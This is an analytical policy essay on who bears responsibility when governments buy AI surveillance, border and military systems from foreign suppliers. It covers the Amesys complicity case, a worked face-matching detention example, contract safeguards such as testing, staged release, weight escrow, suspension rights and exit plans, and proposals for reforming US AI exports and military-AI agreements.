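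France allows criminal charges against companies for complicity, which avoids the American problem of finding a right to sue. In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract with Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya to sell it systems for intercepting communications. Two human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011. According to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, prosecutors thought there were too few grounds to investigate, but an investigating judge went ahead in 2012. Libyan victims joined the case, and in 2016 dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services came to light. In 2021 judges charged the company with complicity in torture, and an appeals court upheld the charges against it and two executives in 2022.

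By April 2025, almost 18 years after the contract, the case had not gone to trial. FIDH, one of the groups behind the complaint, has repeatedly criticised the slow pace. It helped file a second complaint in 2017, after the French magazine Télérama reported that the business had changed its name and sold equipment to Egypt. The Libyan case has continued partly because Gaddafi fell, since a security service seldom gives up such papers while its government is in power. Even if the court convicts, the verdict will come too late to deter a company whose managers expect to have left by then.

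### Three ways to allocate responsibility

The law described so far mostly puts responsibility on the state that uses the system. This has practical advantages. The state made the decision that hurt someone, citizens can vote against its leaders, and a victim knows whom to sue. A state that could shift responsibility to its supplier might also buy systems it did not understand just to have someone to blame.

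The main weakness of holding the buyer responsible is that it may change nothing if the buyer cannot control the system. If a ministry cannot retrain a model, it can obey a court order to fix it only if the supplier agrees to help. Defenders reply that the ministry chose to buy the system and could have refused terms that left it without control. This argument is good for a rich state with several suppliers to choose from, but weaker for a health ministry with only one offer in its language. It fails when the state itself is the abuser, because a government like Myanmar's military regime cannot be expected to compensate the people it watches.

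A second approach holds responsible whoever knew of the danger and could have prevented it. This would include suppliers that now avoid responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues explain why suppliers often keep control of their systems. Software companies used to lose control of a copy once they sold it, but cloud providers keep control through the fixed terms they offer most customers. These providers still disclaim liability for what happens when people use the service.

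But knowledge and control often belong to different parties. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each party can see its *accountability horizon*. A provider usually knows its direct customers and perhaps their customers, but little about anyone further down the chain. In many cases no single party knows and controls enough to assess the risk. Under this approach, nobody would be responsible in those cases, and a supplier could avoid responsibility by never asking what its customers do.

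A court can hold a party responsible for what it should have known, not only for what it knew. If a supplier's billing records give it good reason to ask what a customer is doing and it does not ask, the court can treat it as though it knew the answer. This removes the incentive to stay ignorant, but judges then have to decide how much checking is reasonable, and a supplier that checks too much may breach its customers' privacy.

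The third approach is to divide responsibility by power, so that each party answers for harm in proportion to what it could have done to prevent it. Cobbe and colleagues favour something close to this. They want accountability to be based on a proper understanding of who does what for whom, with particular attention to the few cloud companies on which many others depend. EU judges have moved in this direction in data protection law. They hold each party responsible within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and consider who actually has control as well as what the contract states.

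Critics of shared responsibility argue that it soon leaves nobody responsible. A detained traveller, for example, would have to work out how responsibility was divided among an agency, a software company, a cloud company and a data supplier, each blaming the others. EU data protection law has a tested solution, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of the parties responsible for the damage. That party can then recover a share from the rest. The victim does not have to wait while the parties, which hold the contracts and logs, argue over their shares.

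The user state should probably bear full responsibility to victims, with liability then divided according to each party's power. But if that state's courts are closed to its victims, they should be able to claim directly from a supplier that knew, or should have known, what it was helping to do. Otherwise, suppliers would be best protected from claims when they supplied the worst governments. The foreign policy objection has some weight here, since judges would have to assess another government's conduct. Legislators could address it by limiting these claims to grave abuses, such as torture, and requiring proof that the supplier contributed substantially.

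### A border agency that cannot change the threshold

Suppose an airport's border agency buys a system that compares travellers' faces with a watchlist. Officers hold everyone it flags for about six hours. The supplier uses one alarm threshold for all its customers, and only its engineers can change it.

From 1 January, officers detain 300 people a month, of whom 270 are innocent. On 1 March the agency notices this and asks the supplier for a higher threshold. The supplier makes the change on 1 June. After that, officers detain 100 people a month, of whom 75 are innocent.

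In the first five months, the agency wrongly detains 1,350 people, 540 before anyone notices and 810 afterwards. If the supplier had acted on 1 March, the agency would have wrongly detained 225 people from March to May instead of 810. The supplier's delay therefore added 585 wrongful detentions.

| | The sovereign user is responsible | Knowledge and control decide | Responsibility follows power |
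|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the detainees? | The state, for all 1,350 | The state or the supplier, depending on the month and cause | The state pays all 1,350, then recovers a share |
| January and February | The state | Nobody, unless ignorance was careless | Mostly the state, with a share for the supplier if it never tested the threshold locally |
| March to May | The state | The supplier for its delay; the state for continuing to detain people on the alarms | Both, with a larger share for the supplier than before |
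| Who has a reason to act sooner? | The agency | The supplier once warned; before that, neither has much | Both |

Although the agency could not change the threshold, it controlled what officers did after an alarm. Officers could have compared the traveller with the watchlist photograph and checked the passport before holding anyone. This would have taken a few minutes and spared many innocent travellers. A count of the first week's 70 or so alarms would have exposed the problem in January. The state therefore has a weak excuse even for the months it spent waiting for the supplier.

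The supplier also has a weak excuse after 1 March. It knew the error rate and nobody else could change the setting, yet it took three months to act. It might argue that a higher threshold would miss five wanted people a month, but the country's own authorities should decide how to weigh that risk against the liberty of 195 innocent travellers, and the supplier made that decision for them by delaying.

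If a court set compensation at $400 a person, the state would pay $540,000. If the court also decided that the state and the supplier were equally to blame for the 585 extra detentions, the supplier would owe the state $117,000, half of the $234,000 paid for those detentions. A different judge might choose another split, because no formula can measure how much each party could have done. The detainees would receive the same amount whatever the split.

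Under today's law, the result depends on where the airport is. In an EU country, once the high-risk duties apply, the supplier would have to correct a system that did not meet the Act's requirements, and the agency would have to suspend one it had reason to think was dangerous. Elsewhere, the detainees could probably sue only the agency, under whatever law their courts apply. The supplier's home state would almost certainly owe nothing, because a face-matching system is not a listed weapon and that state did not know about the detentions. The agency could try to recover the $540,000 from the supplier under their contract, but it may have to bear the whole amount if the supplier's standard terms exclude liability for how customers use the service.

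## What conditions could make such a transfer acceptable?

A contract clause giving the supplier one week to change the badly set alarm threshold would have prevented much of the harm at the border agency, sparing more than 500 innocent travellers.

When a government wants a system it cannot oversee, the supplier can refuse, attach conditions to the sale, or sell it without conditions. Selling without conditions is reasonable where mistakes do little harm and staff can easily spot them, as with a tool that drafts routine letters. For systems that help decide whom to detain or what to bomb, the choice is between refusing and setting conditions.

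### The case against refusing

A supplier that refuses also withholds whatever good the system would have done. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that exports can bring advanced AI to countries that might otherwise go without it. Speakers at the African panel recorded by Digital Watch were more doubtful. Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the United Nations, said that hospitals, paid teachers and reliable electricity would solve many problems better than AI. In her research for the World Bank, she found that suppliers were pressing governments to buy systems that often do not work as promised. The loss from a refusal therefore depends on whether the system works, which a recipient without testers cannot tell.

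Refusing to supply a system can also be paternalistic. An elected government may decide that the system is worth the risk, and a foreign company has no obvious right to overrule it. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told the same panel that companies want African customers and that governments should use this to bargain for safety benchmarks and audits. But the minister who signs the contract seldom bears the risk of being misidentified by the system. Some African authors want stricter limits than suppliers do. Abraham Ename Minko's *AI-Powered Early Warning Systems and the Governance of Autonomous Surveillance Technologies*, published by ACCORD, calls for an African charter banning weapons that select targets without meaningful human control, and for continental licences to import surveillance AI.

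Another objection is that a rival will make the sale. Turkey controls nearly two-thirds of the world market for armed drones, according to the Institute for Security Studies, and India and Russia also arm African forces. When Sandvine left Pakistan, Geedge replaced it. One company's refusal may therefore change only who the supplier is. Yet the same argument would justify selling anything to anyone, and the replacement may arrive later, cost more or work less well, any of which can reduce the harm.

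A government that is refused a model can also download an open-weight one. This is less useful to a ministry without engineers, but companies now sell the technical help it lacks. IFP describes Chinese "all-in-one" packages that combine hardware with open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Most buyers are in China, although Huawei and iFlytek advertise sales of one package to nearly 70 other countries. According to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), Beijing has announced draft export controls, which may shrink the supply of new open models.

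These objections are strongest when a recipient lacks skill or access, because conditions such as training and testing rights can provide both. Such conditions do not help when the recipient lacks the will to oversee the system, so the objections are weak in that case. A supplier should refuse to sell surveillance tools or weapons to a secret police force, even if a rival would sell them.

Some weapons may also be unsuitable even for a willing buyer. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand or predict. If an army cannot test a weapon on its own terrain, it may be unable to predict the weapon's effects even if the maker understands them.

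### Disclosure and testing

According to The Future Society, Gor and Yeboah propose that suppliers to African arms buyers declare a weapon's autonomous functions and targeting limits before delivery and give the buyer access to their test evidence. Contracts would require verification at delivery and after updates, and the buyer could suspend or end the contract if the supplier's claims proved false. The analyst Rahel Hassen makes similar recommendations in allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Netta Goussac and Boulanin (2026) recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers of military AI, which would let companies know the cost of complying before they bid.

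These terms restore the power to audit. A buyer can enforce them by withholding part of the price, perhaps a fifth, until the system passes an audit.

The main difficulty is repeated testing. An army that needs 150 days of field trials cannot start again after every monthly update. It could run a short check after a change to the radio software and save full trials for changes to target recognition. But the supplier knows what it changed and may describe a large change as a small one. The army can guard against this by comparing the old and new versions on the same recorded flights.

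The right to test a system does not help a buyer who cannot act on a bad result. An army under attack may keep using a drone that failed its trials because it has no other. Suppliers will also resist full disclosure, and they have some reason to, because a leaked account of how a weapon recognises tanks would help an enemy hide its tanks.

### A shared testing body

Most African armies would struggle to run these tests alone, so Gor and Yeboah want regional assessors to examine sensitive systems under controlled access. Coordinating common terms through the African Union and regional economic communities would spread the cost and give buyers more bargaining power.

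Armies that buy the same drone could save a lot of time by dividing the trials among themselves and sharing the results. If ten armies need 3,000 trials in desert conditions, each can run 300. At 20 trials a day, that takes 15 days instead of 150. This works only if all ten use the same software version, and an army that fights in forests would still need its own trials.

One proposed precedent for a regional AI testing body is the African Commission on Nuclear Energy, which oversees the treaty that made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Member states report to it, and if one suspects another of a violation, the commission can ask the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect. The commission has the political authority but relies on the agency for most of the technical skill. AI has no equivalent agency, so a regional body would have to train its own testers or borrow them from universities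 and foreign institutes. Its task would be easier in one respect, because the testers would mostly check a supplier's claims, which gives the buyer a reason to cooperate, whereas nuclear inspectors check whether a state has kept its own promises.

Funding may be the harder problem. The African Observatory on Responsible AI describes a cycle in which AI governance initiatives start from nothing, run out of money and collapse. It suggests pooling funds in a body attached to an existing institution, such as the African Union's development agency. A 1 percent fee on $200 million of annual purchases would raise $2 million a year, enough for a small staff but not for large field trials.

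Governments that share a body also need to trust one another. Thigo urged African states to stop competing over AI. Armies will probably be the slowest to share, so the body might start with visa and hospital software.

### Releasing a system in stages

In a *staged release*, a system gets more authority as the recipient's staff show that they can oversee it. A visa system might first advise officers who still decide every case, then approve simple applications, and only later recommend refusals. This condition is the most likely to build lasting oversight capacity, because staff practise testing, correcting and stopping the system while it still has little authority.

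The agency can use the 3/*p* rule for testing as a guide to how fast to expand the system's use. If the system has handled *n* cases without a serious error, the agency should expect fewer than three serious errors in the next *n*. It can therefore double the total number of cases handled at each stage. Starting from 3,000 clean tests, the stages would contain 3,000, 6,000, 12,000, 24,000 and 48,000 real applications. Checking all 93,000 at two minutes each would take 3,100 hours, nearly two years' work for one officer. If a serious error appeared, the agency would stay at that stage until it had found the cause.

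The contract should also require trained staff for each stage, and test them with a practical exam in which they find a planted fault, restore an earlier version of the system and run the office for a day without it. Counting staff is not enough. The Afghan Air Force had staff in its Black Hawk maintenance posts but no Black Hawk mechanics. If too many of the trained staff leave, the system goes back a stage. The contract can forbid the supplier to hire them for two years.

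A supplier paid by volume and a minister eager to launch will both want the staff to pass, so someone else should set the exam. Staged release works poorly for an army at war, which may need the whole system at once.

### Escrow of weights and documents

A recipient may also need to run or repair a system after its supplier stops supporting it. Under an *escrow* agreement, a neutral third party keeps the weights, the surrounding software, the documentation and the test records, and releases them if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier going bankrupt or failing to fix a dangerous fault. The recipient, or a company it hires, can then adjust the system or keep it running while switching to another.

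Encryption can reduce the need to trust the escrow agent. The supplier encrypts the deposit, and the parties split the key into three shares, one each for the supplier, the recipient and the agent. Any two shares are enough to open the deposit. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the recipient and the agent can open it together, but neither can do so alone.

The agent should test the deposit after every major update by rebuilding the system from it and running the recipient's own cases on the rebuilt system. If the answers differ from those of the live service, part of the deposit is missing or out of date.

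Storing model weights in escrow is cheap, but running them after release takes expensive chips and engineers, and a ministry without these gains little. The supplier's home government may also forbid the release under its export rules. Developers of the strongest models will probably refuse escrow altogether, because nobody can recall leaked weights. A ministry could then ask for an older or smaller model in escrow, or keep a tested open-weight model as its fallback. Either may be good enough for screening visas.

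### Who can stop the system?

A contract can let either party stop a system, or require both to agree. The choice matters a great deal when one party is bad at noticing faults. Suppose the supplier would notice 90 percent of serious faults and the recipient only 20 percent, independently of each other. They would stop the system for 92 percent of these faults if either can act alone, but for only 18 percent if both must agree.

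Requiring both parties to agree before the system is stopped protects better against a wrongful stop. If each party independently has a 5 percent chance per year of wanting to stop the system for a bad reason, the yearly risk of a wrongful stop is almost 10 percent when either can act alone and 0.25 percent when both must agree.

| Situation | Either party can stop it | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
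| Only the supplier sees a dangerous fault | The supplier stops the system at once | The system runs until the supplier persuades the recipient |
| The supplier demands a higher price | Its threat to stop the system is credible | Its threat is empty |
| The recipient tracks its political opponents | The supplier can end this | The recipient blocks the stop |
| The recipient wants to stop and the supplier objects | The recipient stops it | The supplier can keep it running |
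| Hackers take over the supplier's account | They can shut the system down | They also need the recipient's approval |

A government should never need a foreign company's permission to switch off a system it uses, so any requirement for joint agreement should apply only when the supplier wants to switch it off.

The supplier could also have the power to stop the system only after a delay. Suppose the system needs a digital licence key, and the supplier issues a new one each month that is valid for 90 days. If the supplier withholds the next key, the recipient still has 60 days to prepare. The supplier needs no permanent connection to the system, which leaves hackers fewer ways in. But the supplier couldn't use this method to stop an atrocity quickly, and a key could expire in the middle of a war.

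### Notice of incidents

Neither party can use its power to stop a system over a fault it does not know about. A contract could require a first warning within 72 hours of discovery and a full account later. The supplier would have to warn every customer using the same version, and the recipient would have to report faults it found. Both would name a duty officer so that a warning would not sit in a public inbox, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare case.

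Gor and Yeboah also want protected channels for reporting targeting errors and unauthorised uses, since a soldier who reports a commander's mistake takes a risk. Okolo also pointed to a gap in public records of AI incidents. When she searched existing databases for "Africa", she got material about African Americans. Buyers therefore have little record of what went wrong in neighbouring countries.

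Reporting problems promptly takes few resources compared with testing, but people who expect blame will delay it. A contract can help by penalising late reports and protecting people who report early.

### Exit plans and sudden suspension

Losing a service costs the recipient less if it gets warning. With *N* days' notice, the earlier estimate of loss becomes *V* × (1 − *f*) × (*T* − *N*), for *N* up to *T*. For the service worth $2 million a day, 90 days' notice would halve the loss from $216 million to $108 million. If the ministry had a tested plan to switch within 30 days, 30 days' notice would be enough to eliminate the loss. A good exit plan therefore lets the parties agree on a much shorter notice period.

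Speakers on the African panel recommended avoiding a single supplier and keeping alternatives that do not use AI. The African Observatory wants procedures for discontinuing tools that fail to respect people's rights. A backup also needs to survive whatever disables the main system. CNAS reports that Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that rules keeping data inside the country limited the use of backups abroad.

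No contract can fully prevent a cut-off that the supplier's government orders. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. The company could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). The government did not publish the order at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted. It had lifted the controls by August, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026).

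The White House defended the order as balancing innovation and national security, but Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called it arbitrary and abrupt in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a lesson for buyers: "It is never a good idea to have one option."

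The order named only two models, so a ministry with a tested older model ready could have switched to it. A contract can require the supplier to keep such a model available and to tell the buyer about an order the same day, if the law allows. Home governments could do more by writing a grace period for foreign hospitals and emergency services into an AI export order, just as American sanctions often come with temporary licences that let companies wind down their business. Buyers currently have little to plan around. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had not published its new framework for AI models, and that it was unclear whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

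### When protection from coercion protects abuse

Limits on suspension, like exit plans, protect abusive customers as well as honest ones. Suppose a police force uses face-matching software to identify 40 peaceful protesters a day. If its supplier must give 90 days' notice, the force can identify another 3,600 people before the service ends. The Nimbus contract, as reported, rules out suspension entirely.

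One remedy is to let the supplier suspend service immediately, but only for a few grave abuses listed in the contract, such as attacks on civilians, torture and the tracking of political opponents. The contract could also state what evidence the supplier needs and limit the suspension to the function involved in the abuse. The supplier would always have to give full notice before suspending service over a dispute about price or policy.

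Independent arbitration would help prevent false accusations. Some commercial arbitration rules provide emergency arbitrators who can decide within about two weeks. The supplier could suspend the function at once, but would have to restore it and pay compensation if the arbitrator found no good reason for the suspension. For a service whose loss costs $1.2 million a day, a wrongful suspension of 15 days would cost the supplier $18 million. That would deter extortion, but it would also discourage an honest supplier that was only 80 percent sure of abuse from acting, because its expected penalty would be $3.6 million. Capping compensation for suspensions made in good faith would reduce this problem, though arbitrators would then have to judge the supplier's motives.

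Arbitration cannot work without evidence. Italy's intelligence services would not open their logs to Paragon, and few services would open theirs to a foreign arbitrator. If a weapon works offline, the supplier may never learn of the abuse. Narrow grounds for suspension cannot help either when ambulances and the secret police use the same database, because the supplier cannot cut off the police without also cutting off the ambulances.

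Escrow creates a similar conflict. If every suspension triggered the release of the weights from escrow, a supplier that suspended service to stop an abuse would give the abuser a permanent copy. The contract should therefore block release while an arbitrator reviews the suspension.

If an agreement cannot fully protect the buyer from coercion and also preserve the power to stop abuse, the parties have to choose which danger matters more. A health ministry should get the stronger protection from coercion, because suddenly losing the software could kill patients, and the software gives the ministry little power over its opponents. For a surveillance system, the power to stop abuse should come first, and the supplier should not sell to a security service that rejects this condition.

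### Reforming the American export programme

The American export programme could make some of these conditions standard, but most proposals to reform it focus on market share. Winter-Levy and Tawil want the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft. That might include helping buyers oversee what they buy, though the purpose would be American influence.

Leicht, who wrote before the programme's launch, sees it as a central problem that many governments do not know which kinds of AI they need. A poor sale could later send them to China. His remedy includes helping importers work out what they need, which would be useful to a ministry negotiating a contract. But he also wants the United States to "export lasting path dependency". He would let importers take over ageing hardware after a few years or run open models on it, as long as they did not switch to Chinese systems. This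 would let recipients make some adjustments but make it harder for them to change suppliers.

IFP comes closest to addressing whether buyers can oversee the AI they receive. Its proposed "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit" would give buyers the software and hardware to test American models themselves, for general weaknesses and for compliance with local law. Confidential computing would let them test a closed model on their own premises without seeing its weights, and help confirm that the version they tested is the one they would use. CAISI would lead the toolkit's design, but it belongs to the department that promotes the exports, so a buyer should still write its own test cases.

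The same report favours cloud services run by American companies, partly because they tie commercial success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure" and let the supplier revoke access. Its proposals would therefore strengthen the supplier's leverage as well as the buyer's power to audit. None of its nine recommendations calls for tested exit plans or limits on the supplier's power to suspend service. Its suggested measures of success include contract renewals and data-centre use, both of which would be high even for a customer that could not leave.

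CNAS proposes offering open-weight models to buyers who want to adapt and audit them, and favouring consortia with credible local partners. It also suggests using the programme's financing to help pay for confidential computing. These proposals would restore some power to audit and adjust, although CNAS presents them mainly as a way to keep customers from choosing more accommodating rivals.

The programme could add a modest check without slowing approval. Once a consortium had found a buyer, Commerce could ask who would be able to test, change and stop the system, and make federal finance conditional on satisfactory answers. Some buyers might see this as interference. GPPi worries that Washington will use the programme as leverage, perhaps by offering restricted technology only to countries that buy the whole American package. A condition that gave the buyer more control would be easier to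 defend than using the programme that way.

### What have governments agreed about military AI?

Governments have made no binding agreement on conditions for supplying military AI. The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. In the opening paragraph of its outcome document, REAIM (2026), the states recognise that military AI can help protect civilians and also brings risks. The document is a political declaration, so it creates no legal duty to refuse a sale or attach conditions to one.

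The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, lists 45 endorsing states, only four of them African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal). The United States, China, Russia and Israel are not on the list, so even a strong promise about transfers would not have covered several of the largest suppliers.

In October, a United Nations resolution called for negotiations on further rules for autonomous weapons. It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Hassen reports that Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone co-sponsored it, while Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained. The talks would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. The resolution concerns the use of these weapons, but at the convention's review conference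 in November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to limit their spread as well, which would affect exports.

Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in April 2027, the first in Africa, according to TechCabal's *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi*. Participants could ask suppliers to promise every buyer testing rights and notice of incidents. Turkey, the largest supplier in the count of African military drones, might make that promise even if Washington and Beijing do not, since it has endorsed the A Coruña declaration.
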